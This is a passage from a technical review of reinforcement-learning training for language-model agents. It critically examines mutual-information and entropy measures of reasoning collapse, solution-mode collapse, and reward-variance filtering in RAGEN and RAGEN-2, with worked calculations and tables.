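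The result is close to zero when the reasoning fits every input equally well. Wang and colleagues' "MI z-score" is this result divided by the spread of the mixture scores, with the spread smoothed over training steps.

Because the mixture always includes the true input, the margin before division by length can never exceed log *P*, or 3 bits for eight inputs. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) describes the same ceiling for a widely used estimator of this type. More generally, *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proves that a lower bound estimated from *N* samples cannot exceed the order of ln *N* if it has to hold with high confidence for every distribution. If the information in an agent's reasoning fell from 20 bits to 5, a test with eight inputs could read 3 bits throughout. The estimate would fall only in the last part of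 the decline, when the reasoning could hardly be used to tell eight puzzles apart.

Dividing by length creates a different problem, because the per-token figure rises when the reasoning gets shorter. The same three bits come to 0.01 bits per token over 300 tokens and 0.033 bits per token over 90. The Sokoban agents in *RAGEN* shortened their reasoning by about this much, so the per-token figure could triple even if the reasoning depended no more on the puzzle than before.

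The policy also scores its own reasoning, so the test needs no outside judge. But the policy changes with every update, so equal scores at steps 10 and 300 come from different versions of the scorer. The appendix to *RAGEN-2* analyses a fixed scorer instead and warns that the results are not true mutual information unless the scorer's probabilities match those of the model under study.

The test also does not measure the quality of the reasoning. An agent that copies out the puzzle and then plans badly will pass. In later turns, the input contains the agent's earlier reasoning, so the agent might pass just by repeating itself.

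### How much a correlation of 0.39 can carry

Without filtering, retrieval accuracy in *RAGEN-2* declined well before the success rate did, so it gave early warning, as the spread of rewards did in two of the three PPO runs in *RAGEN*. In *RAGEN-2*'s plots, entropy spiked while retrieval accuracy fell, even though the paper describes this collapse as invisible to entropy. Entropy misleads mainly when people read a high value as a sign that training is going well. A trainer who treated a sudden rise as a warning would have noticed a problem.

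Checking the output format cannot replace measuring mutual information. Some agents in the same study used the required format for their reasoning and actions almost every time, even though their mutual information was low.

Wang and colleagues also compared runs that differed in the strength of the entropy bonus or KL penalty, or in the filter's keep rate. They calculated each measure's Spearman correlation with success, which compares the order of the runs on the two scales and ranges from −1 to 1. The best version of mutual information reached +0.39, while the entropy measures ranged from −0.14 to −0.11. They conclude that mutual information is the better monitor and that entropy's correlation with success has the wrong sign.

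The conclusion about mutual information is plausible, but the support is modest. Its correlation of 0.39 means that mutual information accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in the runs' success ranks. Distinguishing that correlation from zero at the usual 5 per cent level would take about 26 independent runs, and doing the same for entropy's correlation of −0.14 would take nearly 200. The claim that entropy correlates negatively with success is therefore much weaker than the claim that entropy is uninformative.

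The figure of 0.39 is also the highest among several versions of the measure, and picking the highest tends to overstate the result. The choice of runs matters too, because stronger filtering raised both mutual information and success, so part of the correlation may come from the filtering.

A separate comparison in the same paper contains some awkward cases. All the runs trained a three-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, but they chose the tasks for each update differently. The comparison reports each run's retrieval accuracy and entropy at the step where its success rate was highest.

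| Tasks used for updates | Best success | Retrieval accuracy | Entropy | Success ever below 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 17% | 54% | 2.76 | Yes |
| Selected by length of output | 16% | 91% | 1.65 | Yes |
| The half with the highest reward variance | 44% | 89% | 1.47 | No |
| Those with at least a fifth of the largest reward variance | 45% | 36% | 3.01 | No |

In this comparison, the most successful run had the lowest retrieval accuracy and the least successful run had the highest. Across all 12 distinct runs, the rank correlation with success is about −0.16 for retrieval accuracy and −0.05 for entropy. Twelve runs on one game are too few to refute the +0.39 correlation, which comes from a different version of the measure and a different set of runs, but they show that high retrieval accuracy does not guarantee a high success rate.

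Even the lowest score, 36 per cent, is well above the 12.5 per cent expected by chance with eight inputs. At their best steps, all of these agents, including the ones that later failed, had reasoning that was at least partly tied to the puzzle. In practice, "template collapse" means partial drift towards the extreme case in the worked example.

Reward variance, which takes almost no compute to calculate, correlated with reward at 0.63 in *RAGEN-2*. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, since a task the agent never solves has both low reward and low variance. On this evidence, mutual information is worth logging alongside success and reward variance, but it is too weak a predictor to be the sole basis for deciding when to stop a run.

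### Which correct solutions survive

Neither entropy nor mutual information shows whether the lost variety was worth keeping. A model that stops making 20 kinds of mistake becomes less varied, but that loss is harmless. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes this narrowing from the loss of different ways to solve a task correctly.

In all 12 trained models compared, the average entropy per token was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones. Harder questions could have caused the difference, but it also appeared in every model when the comparison was limited to questions where the same model had both succeeded and failed. In 10 of the 12 models, the confidence interval for this second comparison ruled out equal entropy.

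Average entropy can fall simply because the model fails less often. If successful attempts have an entropy of 0.2 and failed ones 0.4, a rise in the success rate from 30 to 70 per cent lowers the average from 0.34 to 0.26, even though neither kind of attempt has become less varied.

To measure the loss that matters, Yu and colleagues keep only attempts with a correct answer and a valid derivation, and sort these by their core strategy. If *q*(*s*) is the share of valid solutions to a problem that use strategy *s*, the effective number of strategies is

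$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_s q(s)\ln q(s)\Big)$$

Four strategies used equally often have an effective number of 4. If one grows to 70 per cent and the others shrink to 10 per cent each, the effective number falls to about 2.6, even though all four still occur. Retention is the effective number after training divided by the effective number before, which is about 64 per cent in this example.

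**Solution-mode collapse**, as they define it, occurs when training concentrates a model's valid solutions on a substantially smaller effective set of strategies and suppresses some that the original model used with non-negligible probability. They call the collapse harmful only if the model also solves fewer problems over many attempts or copes less well with unfamiliar ones. A model that merely settles on one wording for each strategy has not collapsed under this definition.

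Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 8,000 maths problems with GRPO and five related algorithms. The table shows accuracy and Pass@64 on the MATH500 maths problems, and the share of strategies retained, all in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy, one attempt | Pass@64 | Strategies retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 |
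| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 |

Every algorithm lost some variety, mostly without obvious damage. GRPO lost about 6 per cent of its effective strategies while Pass@64 stayed level. Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies, yet it had the best single-attempt accuracy and kept 96 per cent of its strategies.

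GTPO is the exception. Its entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, and it still answered far more problems correctly on the first attempt than the untrained model did. It also lost the most strategies, and its Pass@64 dropped by about seven points, which fits the definition of harmful collapse. Entropy was therefore a correct indicator of harmful collapse in the worst case in this set, but a misleading one for Clip-Cov.

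Among the six trained models, retention and Pass@64 have a rank correlation of 0.812. This falls short of the 0.886 needed for significance at the usual 5 per cent level with six models, and Yu and colleagues call the association exploratory. They ran each algorithm once and used a model to judge which derivations were valid.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid that reliance on a judging model. They use tasks in which a program can identify each solution exactly, such as colouring a graph so that neighbouring points differ. Their measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions:

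$$1 - \sum_s q(s)^2$$

They count any decline in this probability during training as solution-mode collapse, even if it does no harm. With Qwen2.5-3B, the probability declined in 14 of 15 combinations of algorithm and task type. Before training, the model could solve 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training, that number fell to 22 in the worst case.

This loss is hard to compare with the apparently much smaller one in maths because the two studies count different things. A single colouring is a far narrower category than a mathematical strategy, so a model can lose many colourings without losing any strategies. d'Aliberti and colleagues also made eight passes over their training problems, compared with one in the maths study.

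Counting the different correct answers in a fixed number of attempts can hide collapse, because the count also rises when the model is right more often. The probability that two correct answers differ avoids this fault. Suppose a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, using two solutions equally often. Eight attempts then yield 0.67 different solutions on average. After training, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time but uses one of the two solutions for 95 per cent of its successes. The count nearly doubles, to 1.31, while the probability that two correct answers differ falls from 0.5 to 0.095.

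The strongest models can answer accurately but with little variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 128 colouring problems, with eight attempts at each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the model averaged only 1.16 different colourings per problem.

### Varied reasoning and varied actions

An agent's actions determine what it sees next, so narrowing in actions can matter more than narrowing in text. The measure in *RAGEN-2* excludes actions, so an agent that described every Sokoban layout accurately but always pushed upwards would still have high mutual information.

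Experiments that resample parts of an agent's output show that its reasoning and actions can be only loosely connected. In the ALFWorld probe from *State-OPD*, resampling the reasoning often led to the same action, and when the reasoning was held constant, the action usually stayed the same too. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), however, tool calls resampled from the same reasoning still differed in substance. The kind of action may explain the difference, since a household command is short and a tool call requires the agent to fill in more.

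Reasoning can also be accurate about the input without guiding the agent's action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied this in a small grid world without randomness. Agents that explicitly reported the state of the world did not always act on it, and when they corrected a mistaken belief, they rarely changed their action at the same moment. Yet replacing the opening of the reasoning, or inserting one suggested action, strongly changed which action the agent preferred. A high retrieval score would show that the reasoning reflects the puzzle, but a different part of the reasoning may determine the move.

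Longer reasoning does not guarantee more varied behaviour. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* found that, in board games, supervised training reduced the variety of moves especially strongly when the model reasoned before moving.

Surface measures fail in a similar way when the action is a piece of code. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) followed autonomous research loops, in which an agent repeatedly edits a program. A score for surface diversity stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 throughout, but the entropy of the underlying algorithms fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats (units of entropy based on the natural logarithm) between iterations 30 and 300. That is a drop from nearly six effective kinds of algorithm to just over three.

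Counting actions directly requires deciding which differences matter. Two Sokoban routes that swap the order of two harmless steps may count as one behaviour or two. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) leaves that choice to the user, who specifies descriptors for each task.

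## What the mathematics of reward variance proves about filtering

*RAGEN-2* (Wang et al.) uses the equations for a single training update to argue that template collapse is caused by tasks on which the model's attempts all earn nearly equal rewards. Its proofs show that the model learns little from such tasks. Its arguments that training on them also does damage are weaker, and one of its own theorems counts against part of that claim.

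### The gradient bound

Take one task *x*. Let *A* be a rollout's reward minus the task's average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Let *s* be the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, which is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that rollout more likely. The task's gradient is the average of their product over rollouts:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}[A\,s]$$

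By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product cannot exceed the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. For any direction *u* of length one, this gives

$$|u \cdot g(x)| = |\mathbb{E}[A\,(u \cdot s)]| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(u \cdot s)^2]} \le \sqrt{V(x)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}$$

Here *V*(*x*) is the reward variance, which equals the average of *A*² because *A* averages to zero. The last step holds because no component of a vector is longer than the vector itself. The inequality applies in every direction, including the gradient's own, so it limits the gradient's length:

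$$\|g(x)\| \le C(x)\sqrt{V(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}$$

Cutting the variance to a quarter halves the ceiling, and at zero variance the gradient is zero. *C* is constant for a given task and policy, but it can differ between tasks and change as the model trains.

This is only an upper bound. An agent that always pulls the risky Bandit arm has a reward variance of 0.1875, so the bound allows a gradient of up to 0.43 *C*. The true gradient is zero, because the payout does not depend on what the agent wrote. High variance allows a strong gradient but does not guarantee one, so a filter that keeps high-variance tasks can still keep tasks with no gradient.

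For pass-or-fail rewards there is an exact formula. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when *k* of *G* rollouts succeed, GRPO's update for the task is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-})$$

The bracket is the average *s* of the successes minus the average *s* of the failures. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation, which is 0.433 for one success in four. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the factor is squared, giving 0.1875.

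Bay and Yearick describe the standard deviation as the length of the update, which is true only when the bracket has length one, as in the one-parameter model they use for most of their analysis. In a language model, the bracket's length varies. It is short when successes and failures have similar text, so even an evenly split group then produces a small update.

### Unanimous groups and dynamic sampling

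Suppose an agent solves a task with probability *p*, receiving a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Squaring 1 or 0 doesn't change it, so the average reward and the average squared reward are both *p*, and the variance is *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). This peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half.

A group is unanimous if all *G* rollouts succeed, which has probability *p*^*G*, or if all fail, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. The chance of a unanimous group is therefore

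$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate *p* | Reward variance | Unanimous, *G* = 8 | Unanimous, *G* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92.3% | 85.1% |

Success rates of 0.1 and 0.01 give the same figures as 0.9 and 0.99. So as an agent masters its tasks, more of its groups produce no reward-driven update. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be unanimous.

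*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, turns this into a rule called dynamic sampling. The trainer samples 16 answers to each problem, drops every problem whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing new problems until it has a full batch of 512. Wang and colleagues treat dynamic sampling as the mildest setting of their own filter, a setting that removes only tasks with no reward variance.

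*DAPO* justifies the rule on grounds of efficiency. As training goes on, the model solves more of the problems on every attempt. If these problems stay in the batch, fewer problems supply a gradient, and the average gradient over the batch becomes smaller and more sensitive to noise. Dynamic sampling was the last of several changes added to the recipe, and it raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

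The recipe also leaves out the KL penalty, and its objective has no entropy bonus, so a unanimous group contributes exactly zero to the update. The group wastes a place in the batch, but dropping it cannot remove a harmful gradient. Unanimous groups can do damage under GRPO only if there is a second source of gradient, such as a KL penalty or an entropy bonus.

The rule also discards tasks that are difficult but solvable. If an agent solves a task 5 per cent of the time, all the attempts in a group of 16 have the same result in 44 per cent of cases, and all the attempts in a group of eight do in 66 per cent. Bay and Yearick calculate that such a task needs 69 attempts to reach 95 per cent of the average gradient it would have with very large groups, compared with 11 for a task the agent solves half the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives harder tasks more attempts, instead of sampling every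 task equally and discarding the groups that tie.

### The argument that low-variance tasks do harm

Wang and colleagues find the second source of gradient in the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. They split each task's update into a task gradient, which depends on rewards, and a regularization gradient, which comes from the two added terms and does not. Their argument has three steps:

1. When reward variance is low, the gradient bound forces the task gradient to be small.
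2. The regularization gradient stays the same size, so it makes up a larger share of the update.
3. The added terms act on all inputs alike, so they gradually erase the differences in how the model reasons about different inputs.

To illustrate the second step, suppose *C* is 1 and the regularization gradient has length 0.1. At a reward variance of 0.25, the task gradient has length at most 0.5, so regularization contributes at least 17 per cent of the two gradients' combined length. Its share is at least 50 per cent at a variance of 0.0099 and 100 per cent at zero variance.

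To check these proportions, Wang and colleagues sorted training tasks by reward variance into six equal-sized buckets and measured both gradients in each. The task gradient grew with reward variance from each bucket to the next, while the regularization gradient stayed flat. Both algorithms they tested showed this pattern.

However, their account of the lowest bucket is inconsistent. They write in the text that task gradients nearly vanish there, but in the figure caption that substantial gradients persist. Their argument requires regularization to dominate, which it would if the task gradients vanished. But if substantial gradients persist with almost no reward variance behind them, they must be mostly noise, which would be a different explanation of the harm.

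PPO can easily produce this kind of noise, because rollouts with equal rewards still have nonzero advantages when the critic's prediction is wrong. The resulting pushes cancel over very many rollouts, because *s* averages to zero, but not completely in a group of 16. The gradient bound assumes that the algorithm subtracts the task's true average reward, so it does not rule out this leftover push. GRPO can produce something similar when its division enlarges tiny differences in reward. In both cases, dropping low-variance groups could help by removing noise, whatever the added terms do.

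*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) directly tested the zero-variance case on mathematics problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted problems from the MATH collection 512 times each. The researchers then trained it on 190 problems that it had either always or never solved, using GRPO with a default KL weight of 0.001. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update, as the first two steps of the argument predict. But the paper concludes that such problems mainly keep the model close to where it started, and it does not report that the model's reasoning became generic.

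The same researchers also trained the model on one problem at a time. In three runs, the average reward was 0.00 at both the start and the end, and accuracy on a separate test, MATH-500, finished between 62.8 and 64.0 per cent, compared with 64.0 before training. In another run, the model began by solving a hard problem only occasionally. Its average reward rose from 0.02 to 1.00, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 48.0 per cent. A filter would drop the unsolved problems, which did almost no harm, and keep the damaging one once successes appeared. These runs measured accuracy on single-turn maths, so they do not establish what happens to an agent's reasoning over many turns.

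### What the added terms pull towards

The third step is the weakest. The KL penalty has the same weight for every input, but its target varies, because it pulls the policy towards what the reference model would write about each puzzle. If the reference model reasons differently about different puzzles, a policy held close to it will too.

Wang and colleagues prove in Appendix L that if the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most ε for every input, then the two models' mutual information between input and reasoning differs by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as ε does. They conclude that a strong KL constraint preserves input dependence without necessarily increasing it. Unless the reference model already ignored its inputs, this conflicts with their claim in the main text that the regularization gradient drives mutual information towards zero.

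The theorem's limit is too loose to be useful for a language model, as the paper acknowledges, because it grows with the number of possible texts. For 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 and an ε of 0.01 nats, the two models' mutual information could differ by more than 700 bits. But the KL penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference model, so it can undo input dependence that training has added, bringing it back to the reference model's level.

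The entropy bonus is a more likely cause. On its own, it favours making every token equally likely whatever the input, and a policy that did so would have no mutual information between input and response. In less extreme cases, the bonus lowers mutual information only if it adds more variety among responses to the same input than among responses overall. In Appendix M, Wang and colleagues call this plausible but do not prove it.

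A short calculation shows what the two terms do together when rewards play no part. For a fixed context, let π₀ be the reference model's distribution over the next token, and let the KL penalty and entropy bonus have weights λ_K and λ_H. The distribution that best satisfies both terms is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)^{\lambda_K/(\lambda_K+\lambda_H)}$$

With equal weights, as in the 2025 *RAGEN* runs, the exponent is one half. The result is equivalent to sampling from the reference model at a temperature of 2, which flattens its distribution.

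An example with two equally likely puzzles and two possible plans, each a single token, shows the effect on mutual information. The reference model writes the first plan 90 per cent of the time for the first puzzle and 10 per cent for the second, which gives a mutual information of 0.53 bits. With the KL penalty and the entropy bonus at equal weight, these rates become 75 and 25 per cent, and the mutual information falls to 0.19 bits. It would stay at 0.53 bits with the KL penalty alone and fall to zero with the entropy bonus alone.

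The added terms can therefore reduce input dependence, but only because of the entropy bonus, which makes the text more random. A trainer worried about this could lower the bonus instead of filtering tasks.

The paper's own runs also fit the third step badly. Wang and colleagues plot six more measures related to mutual information. They report that these measures deteriorated sharply without filtering but stayed stable with any one of three interventions: entropy regularization, KL regularization or their filter. If the two added terms were the main cause of template collapse, using more of them should have made it worse. (Elsewhere in the paper, pushing entropy too high did make training unstable.)

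### Signal, luck and the size of the error

Another theorem in *RAGEN-2* concerns the signal-to-noise ratio. This is the length of a task's true gradient divided by the typical error of an estimate from *G* rollouts. The theorem splits each reward into a part that depends on the rollout and a part that is luck, with variance σ²(*x*). The result is

$$\text{SNR}(x) \le \sqrt{G}\,\frac{\sqrt{V(x)}}{\sigma(x)}$$

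*V*(*x*) is the variance of the observed rewards, which already includes the luck, so it cannot be smaller than σ²(*x*) and the right-hand side cannot fall below √*G*. With 16 rollouts, the bound is at least 4 for every task, even one whose rewards are pure luck and whose true ratio is zero. The bound therefore does not support the paper's interpretation that noise dominates when reward variance is low compared with luck. In a game without randomness, such as Sokoban, σ is zero and the bound places no limit on the ratio.

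The theorem can be repaired. Luck has no connection with *s*, so it drops out of the true gradient, and the same Cauchy–Schwarz step then works with only the part of the variance that depends on the rollout:

$$\text{SNR}(x) \le \sqrt{G}\,\frac{\sqrt{V(x) - \sigma^2(x)}}{\sigma(x)}$$

This version does fall to zero when all the variance is luck. However, a filter has access only to *V*(*x*), and the two quantities can rank tasks differently. Suppose an agent crossing a map of slippery ice uses two routes equally often, and they succeed 60 and 40 per cent of the time. Its reward variance is 0.25, of which 0.24 is luck. On a second map, where the agent never slips, 90 per cent of its rollouts take a route that always succeeds and the rest take one that always fails. The variance there is 0.09, all of it from the agent's choices, yet the filter would rank the slippery map higher.

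Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem on the error of the whole update. If the gradient estimate from group *i* has error variance σ_i², and the trainer averages over a set *S* of *n* kept groups, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \in S}\sigma_i^2$$

They take this to mean that dropping noisy groups with low reward variance lowers the error. But when every group is equally noisy, the formula reduces to σ²/*n*, so keeping four groups out of eight doubles the squared error. Dropping half the groups lowers the error only if the average σ² of the dropped groups is more than three times that of the kept ones.

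The paper's assumptions give little reason to expect this. Without GRPO's division, groups with small advantages tend to have small errors. The division gives all mixed groups advantages of the same overall size, so equal noise is a reasonable first guess. A badly trained PPO critic could make low-variance groups noisier, but the theorem does not specifically cover that case.

The formula also measures error against the average gradient of the kept tasks rather than of all tasks. According to a remark in the paper, the filtered estimate is generally biased relative to the average over all tasks. Filtering therefore changes the training objective somewhat, giving more weight to tasks with uncertain outcomes, and a smaller error in estimating the new objective's gradient would not show that the new objective is better.

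If a GRPO batch has four mixed and four unanimous groups, with no added terms, averaging over only the mixed groups doubles both the gradient and its error, so their ratio stays the same. This resembles raising the learning rate. Wang and colleagues rescale the loss when they filter to keep the step size comparable.

The paper's last argument about noise is that it accumulates. Independent errors that average to zero still move the parameters, and the expected squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, so four times as many steps double the typical distance. This is a fair reason to avoid useless updates, but it does not explain why the model would drift towards generic reasoning in particular. The KL penalty, which the same paper counts as a source of harm, would also resist this drift.

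### A loss that leaves the variance unchanged

Even a perfect estimate of reward variance would not show whether an agent is losing ways to solve a task. Suppose an agent knows two methods for a puzzle, uses each in half its rollouts, and succeeds half the time with either. Its success rate is 0.5 and its reward variance is 0.25, and both stay the same if it abandons one method. The effective number of strategies, by Yu and colleagues' measure, falls from two to one, but the filter ranks the puzzle as before.

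Chance can cause this loss. The average gradient neither causes nor prevents it, because both methods earn the same reward. In a group of 16 rollouts, eight per method, one method might succeed five times and the other three, and the update then favours the luckier method. The next batch may favour the other one. But once a method has become very rare, the agent has almost no opportunity to learn it again. A filter that favours high reward variance keeps this puzzle in training throughout.

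The filter can also protect variety once the agent has become good at a task. If both methods come to succeed 99 per cent of the time, the reward variance drops to 0.0099, and in most groups of 16 all the rewards are the same. The filter then leaves the puzzle out of most updates, so the puzzle cannot shift the balance between the methods in those updates. Other tasks could still shift it, since all tasks share the same parameters.

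### Where the loss of entropy comes from

Entropy collapse has a theory of its own, and it involves a different quantity from reward variance. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training whenever nobody intervened, and that performance levelled off as it did. They fitted an equation linking performance *R* to entropy *H*:

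$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

On this account, when *a* is positive, a model improves only by losing entropy, and its performance reaches a ceiling of *b* − *a* when entropy reaches zero.

*CE-GPPO* (2025) gives the derivation behind the theory. The derivation treats the score of each possible token *a*, called its logit, as a separate adjustable number.

1. For a small step, the change in entropy is approximately the sum, over tokens, of the change in each logit times its effect on entropy.
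2. The effect of a token's logit on entropy is −π(*a*)(log π(*a*) + *H*). Raising the logit of an already likely token therefore lowers entropy, and raising that of an unlikely one increases it.
3. A policy-gradient step with learning rate η changes each logit by η π(*a*) *A*(*a*), where *A*(*a*) is the token's advantage.

Putting these together gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\; \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

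*Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a simpler version for a related algorithm, the natural policy gradient, in which the second argument of the covariance is only *A*(*a*). In both versions, entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which usually means that the model's likely choices also receive the most reward.

Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If only the likely token earns a reward of 1, entropy falls by about 0.071 η, and if only the unlikely one does, entropy rises by the same amount. The reward variance is 0.16 in both cases, so a filter based on reward variance would keep both or drop both.

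According to *ENVS* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training with PPO, GRPO and two other algorithms. *ENVS* adds that the entropy losses compound, because each update samples from a policy that the last one narrowed. The formula allows entropy to rise whenever unlikely choices turn out to be the good ones, so the paper's conclusion that this kind of training cannot raise entropy without a bonus is too strong as a general rule.

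*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how each sampled token changes entropy. In the two-token example, an advantage of 1 on the likely token lowers entropy by 0.089 η, while the same advantage on the unlikely token raises it by 0.355 η, four times as much. If both tokens always receive the same advantage, these effects cancel on average, because the model samples the likely token four times as often. Entropy falls steadily because likely tokens receive higher advantages than unlikely ones.

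With few samples, the balance is uneven. A token with a probability of 0.01 is absent from 85 per cent of groups of 16 samples, so most updates cannot reinforce it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that entropy collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse. When they trained models using only the updates that raise entropy, the models kept their variety but learned less. Using only the updates that lower entropy brought early gains, followed by less exploration.

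Clipping, the limit on how far one batch can move a token's probability, adds to the imbalance. In *DAPO*'s example, which uses the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted because its ceiling would be 1.08. In the maths run whose entropy collapsed, Xu and colleagues found that updates lowering entropy outweighed those raising it during the first 50 steps. When they raised the upper limit, the tokens that still hit it were mostly ones that would have increased entropy. A theoretical analysis in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) reaches a matching result.

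The covariance formula predicts whole runs less well. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports generally weak rank correlations between the covariance and the measured change in entropy. It suggests that the optimizer may be responsible, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, which real training does not use. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports behaviour that contradicts the prediction, and links it to clipping. Zhang and colleagues, however, report that their token-level version closely tracks local changes in entropy. The theory seems sound for explaining why small updates tend to narrow a policy, but unreliable for predicting when a particular run will collapse.

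This theory gives no reason to expect that dropping unanimous groups will delay entropy collapse under GRPO. Unanimous groups have zero advantages, so all of the reward-driven loss of entropy comes from mixed groups, which the filter keeps. If the trainer uses an entropy bonus, dropping the unanimous groups also removes the upward pressure on entropy that the bonus would have applied there. Dropping groups that are lopsided but not unanimous could delay collapse or speed it up, depending on whether the agent's usual behaviour on those tasks succeeds or fails.

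Mixed groups can also push a policy into disorder. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that a group's update can make all its rollouts less likely, including the successful ones, which shifts probability to other text. This happens when the rollouts are similar enough that their gradients point in much the same direction, and the failures' gradients are sufficiently larger than the successes'. The proof is consistent with the loss of probability that Deng and colleagues saw in the correct rollouts of their search agents.

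Once nearly every response fails, a reward-variance filter has few groups to choose from. Yu and colleagues describe a seven-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov, a method that blocks updates to some of the tokens with the highest covariance. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000, and the share of its responses with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Around that time, most updates contained no reward variance to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to block. *What Broke & Why* likewise reports that Clip-Cov slows collapse but does not prevent every case. A reward-variance filter would have had the same difficulty in that run, because it can only select groups whose rewards already differ.

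## First controlled experiments: keeping only tasks with uncertain outcomes

The equations don't show whether dropping low-variance tasks would delay collapse in practice. Wang and colleagues tested this in *RAGEN*. In two of their runs, the spread of rewards had fallen before the mean reward did, so they asked whether an agent should train more on tasks whose outcome was still uncertain. They built a filter that keeps these tasks and made it part of StarPO-S, a stabilised version of their training method.

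### How the filter works

The uncertainty of a task is the standard deviation of the total reward over the agent's attempts at it. For a task that starts in situation *s*₀,

$$U(s_0) = \text{Std}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0)}\,[R(\tau)]$$

The trainer estimates this from the task's group of 16 rollouts, ranks the tasks in the batch, and updates the model only on the top *p* per cent. It discards the other rollouts and repeats the procedure with new ones at the next step.

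Suppose a batch holds eight FrozenLake maps, and the agent solves them 0, 0, 1, 3, 8, 12, 16 and 16 times out of 16. The standard deviations of the outcomes are 0, 0, 0.24, 0.39, 0.50, 0.43, 0 and 0. A keep rate of 50 per cent retains the four maps with mixed results. A rate of 75 per cent also retains two maps with a standard deviation of zero, while 25 per cent retains only the maps with 8 and 12 successes. The keep rate fixes the number of maps retained, so at 25 per cent the trainer would keep two maps even if the agent had failed every attempt on all eight, and would drop six even if all eight had mixed results.

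The ranking has to be repeated during training because the tasks with uncertain outcomes change as the agent learns. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that only about 20 per cent of tasks gave differing rewards when models learned to call software tools, and that tasks could move in and out of this group. However, the set of tasks that the model always solved was fairly stable from one pass through the data to the next. The paper uses this stability to predict which tasks will be uninformative and skip their rollouts, whereas *RAGEN* has to generate every rollout before its filter can discard any.

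Wang and colleagues took the idea from active learning, a branch of machine learning that Burr Settles surveyed in 2009. Because labels are expensive, an active learner selects the examples that should improve it most, often those for which its predictions are least certain. The analogy is loose because active learning selects examples before they are labeled, while the filter selects tasks after the agent has played and scored all 128 rollouts. The filter therefore saves only the computation for the updates.

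The spread of rewards also reflects luck. In Bandit, every group faces the same choice between two arms, so luck alone determines the ranking. Suppose the agent pulls each arm eight times in each of two groups, and the risky arm pays out four times in the first group but only once in the second. The standard deviations are about 0.39 and 0.23, so the filter ranks the first group higher. The risky arm averages 0.5 in the first group, far above the safe arm's 0.15, but 0.125 in the second, where it looks worse than the safe arm.

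The filter thus makes the risky arm look better to the agent than it is. This helps here because the risky arm is the better choice. But if it paid out only 10 per cent of the time, it would be the worse choice, and it would still average about 0.22 in the top two of eight groups, which the filter keeps. An improvement on Bandit is therefore weak evidence that training on uncertain tasks helps.

### The keep-rate sweep

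In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues varied the share of rollouts that the filter kept. With PPO on FrozenLake, training without the filter stayed stable until about step 100. Keeping 75 per cent of the rollouts extended the stable period to step 140, and keeping 50 per cent avoided collapse.

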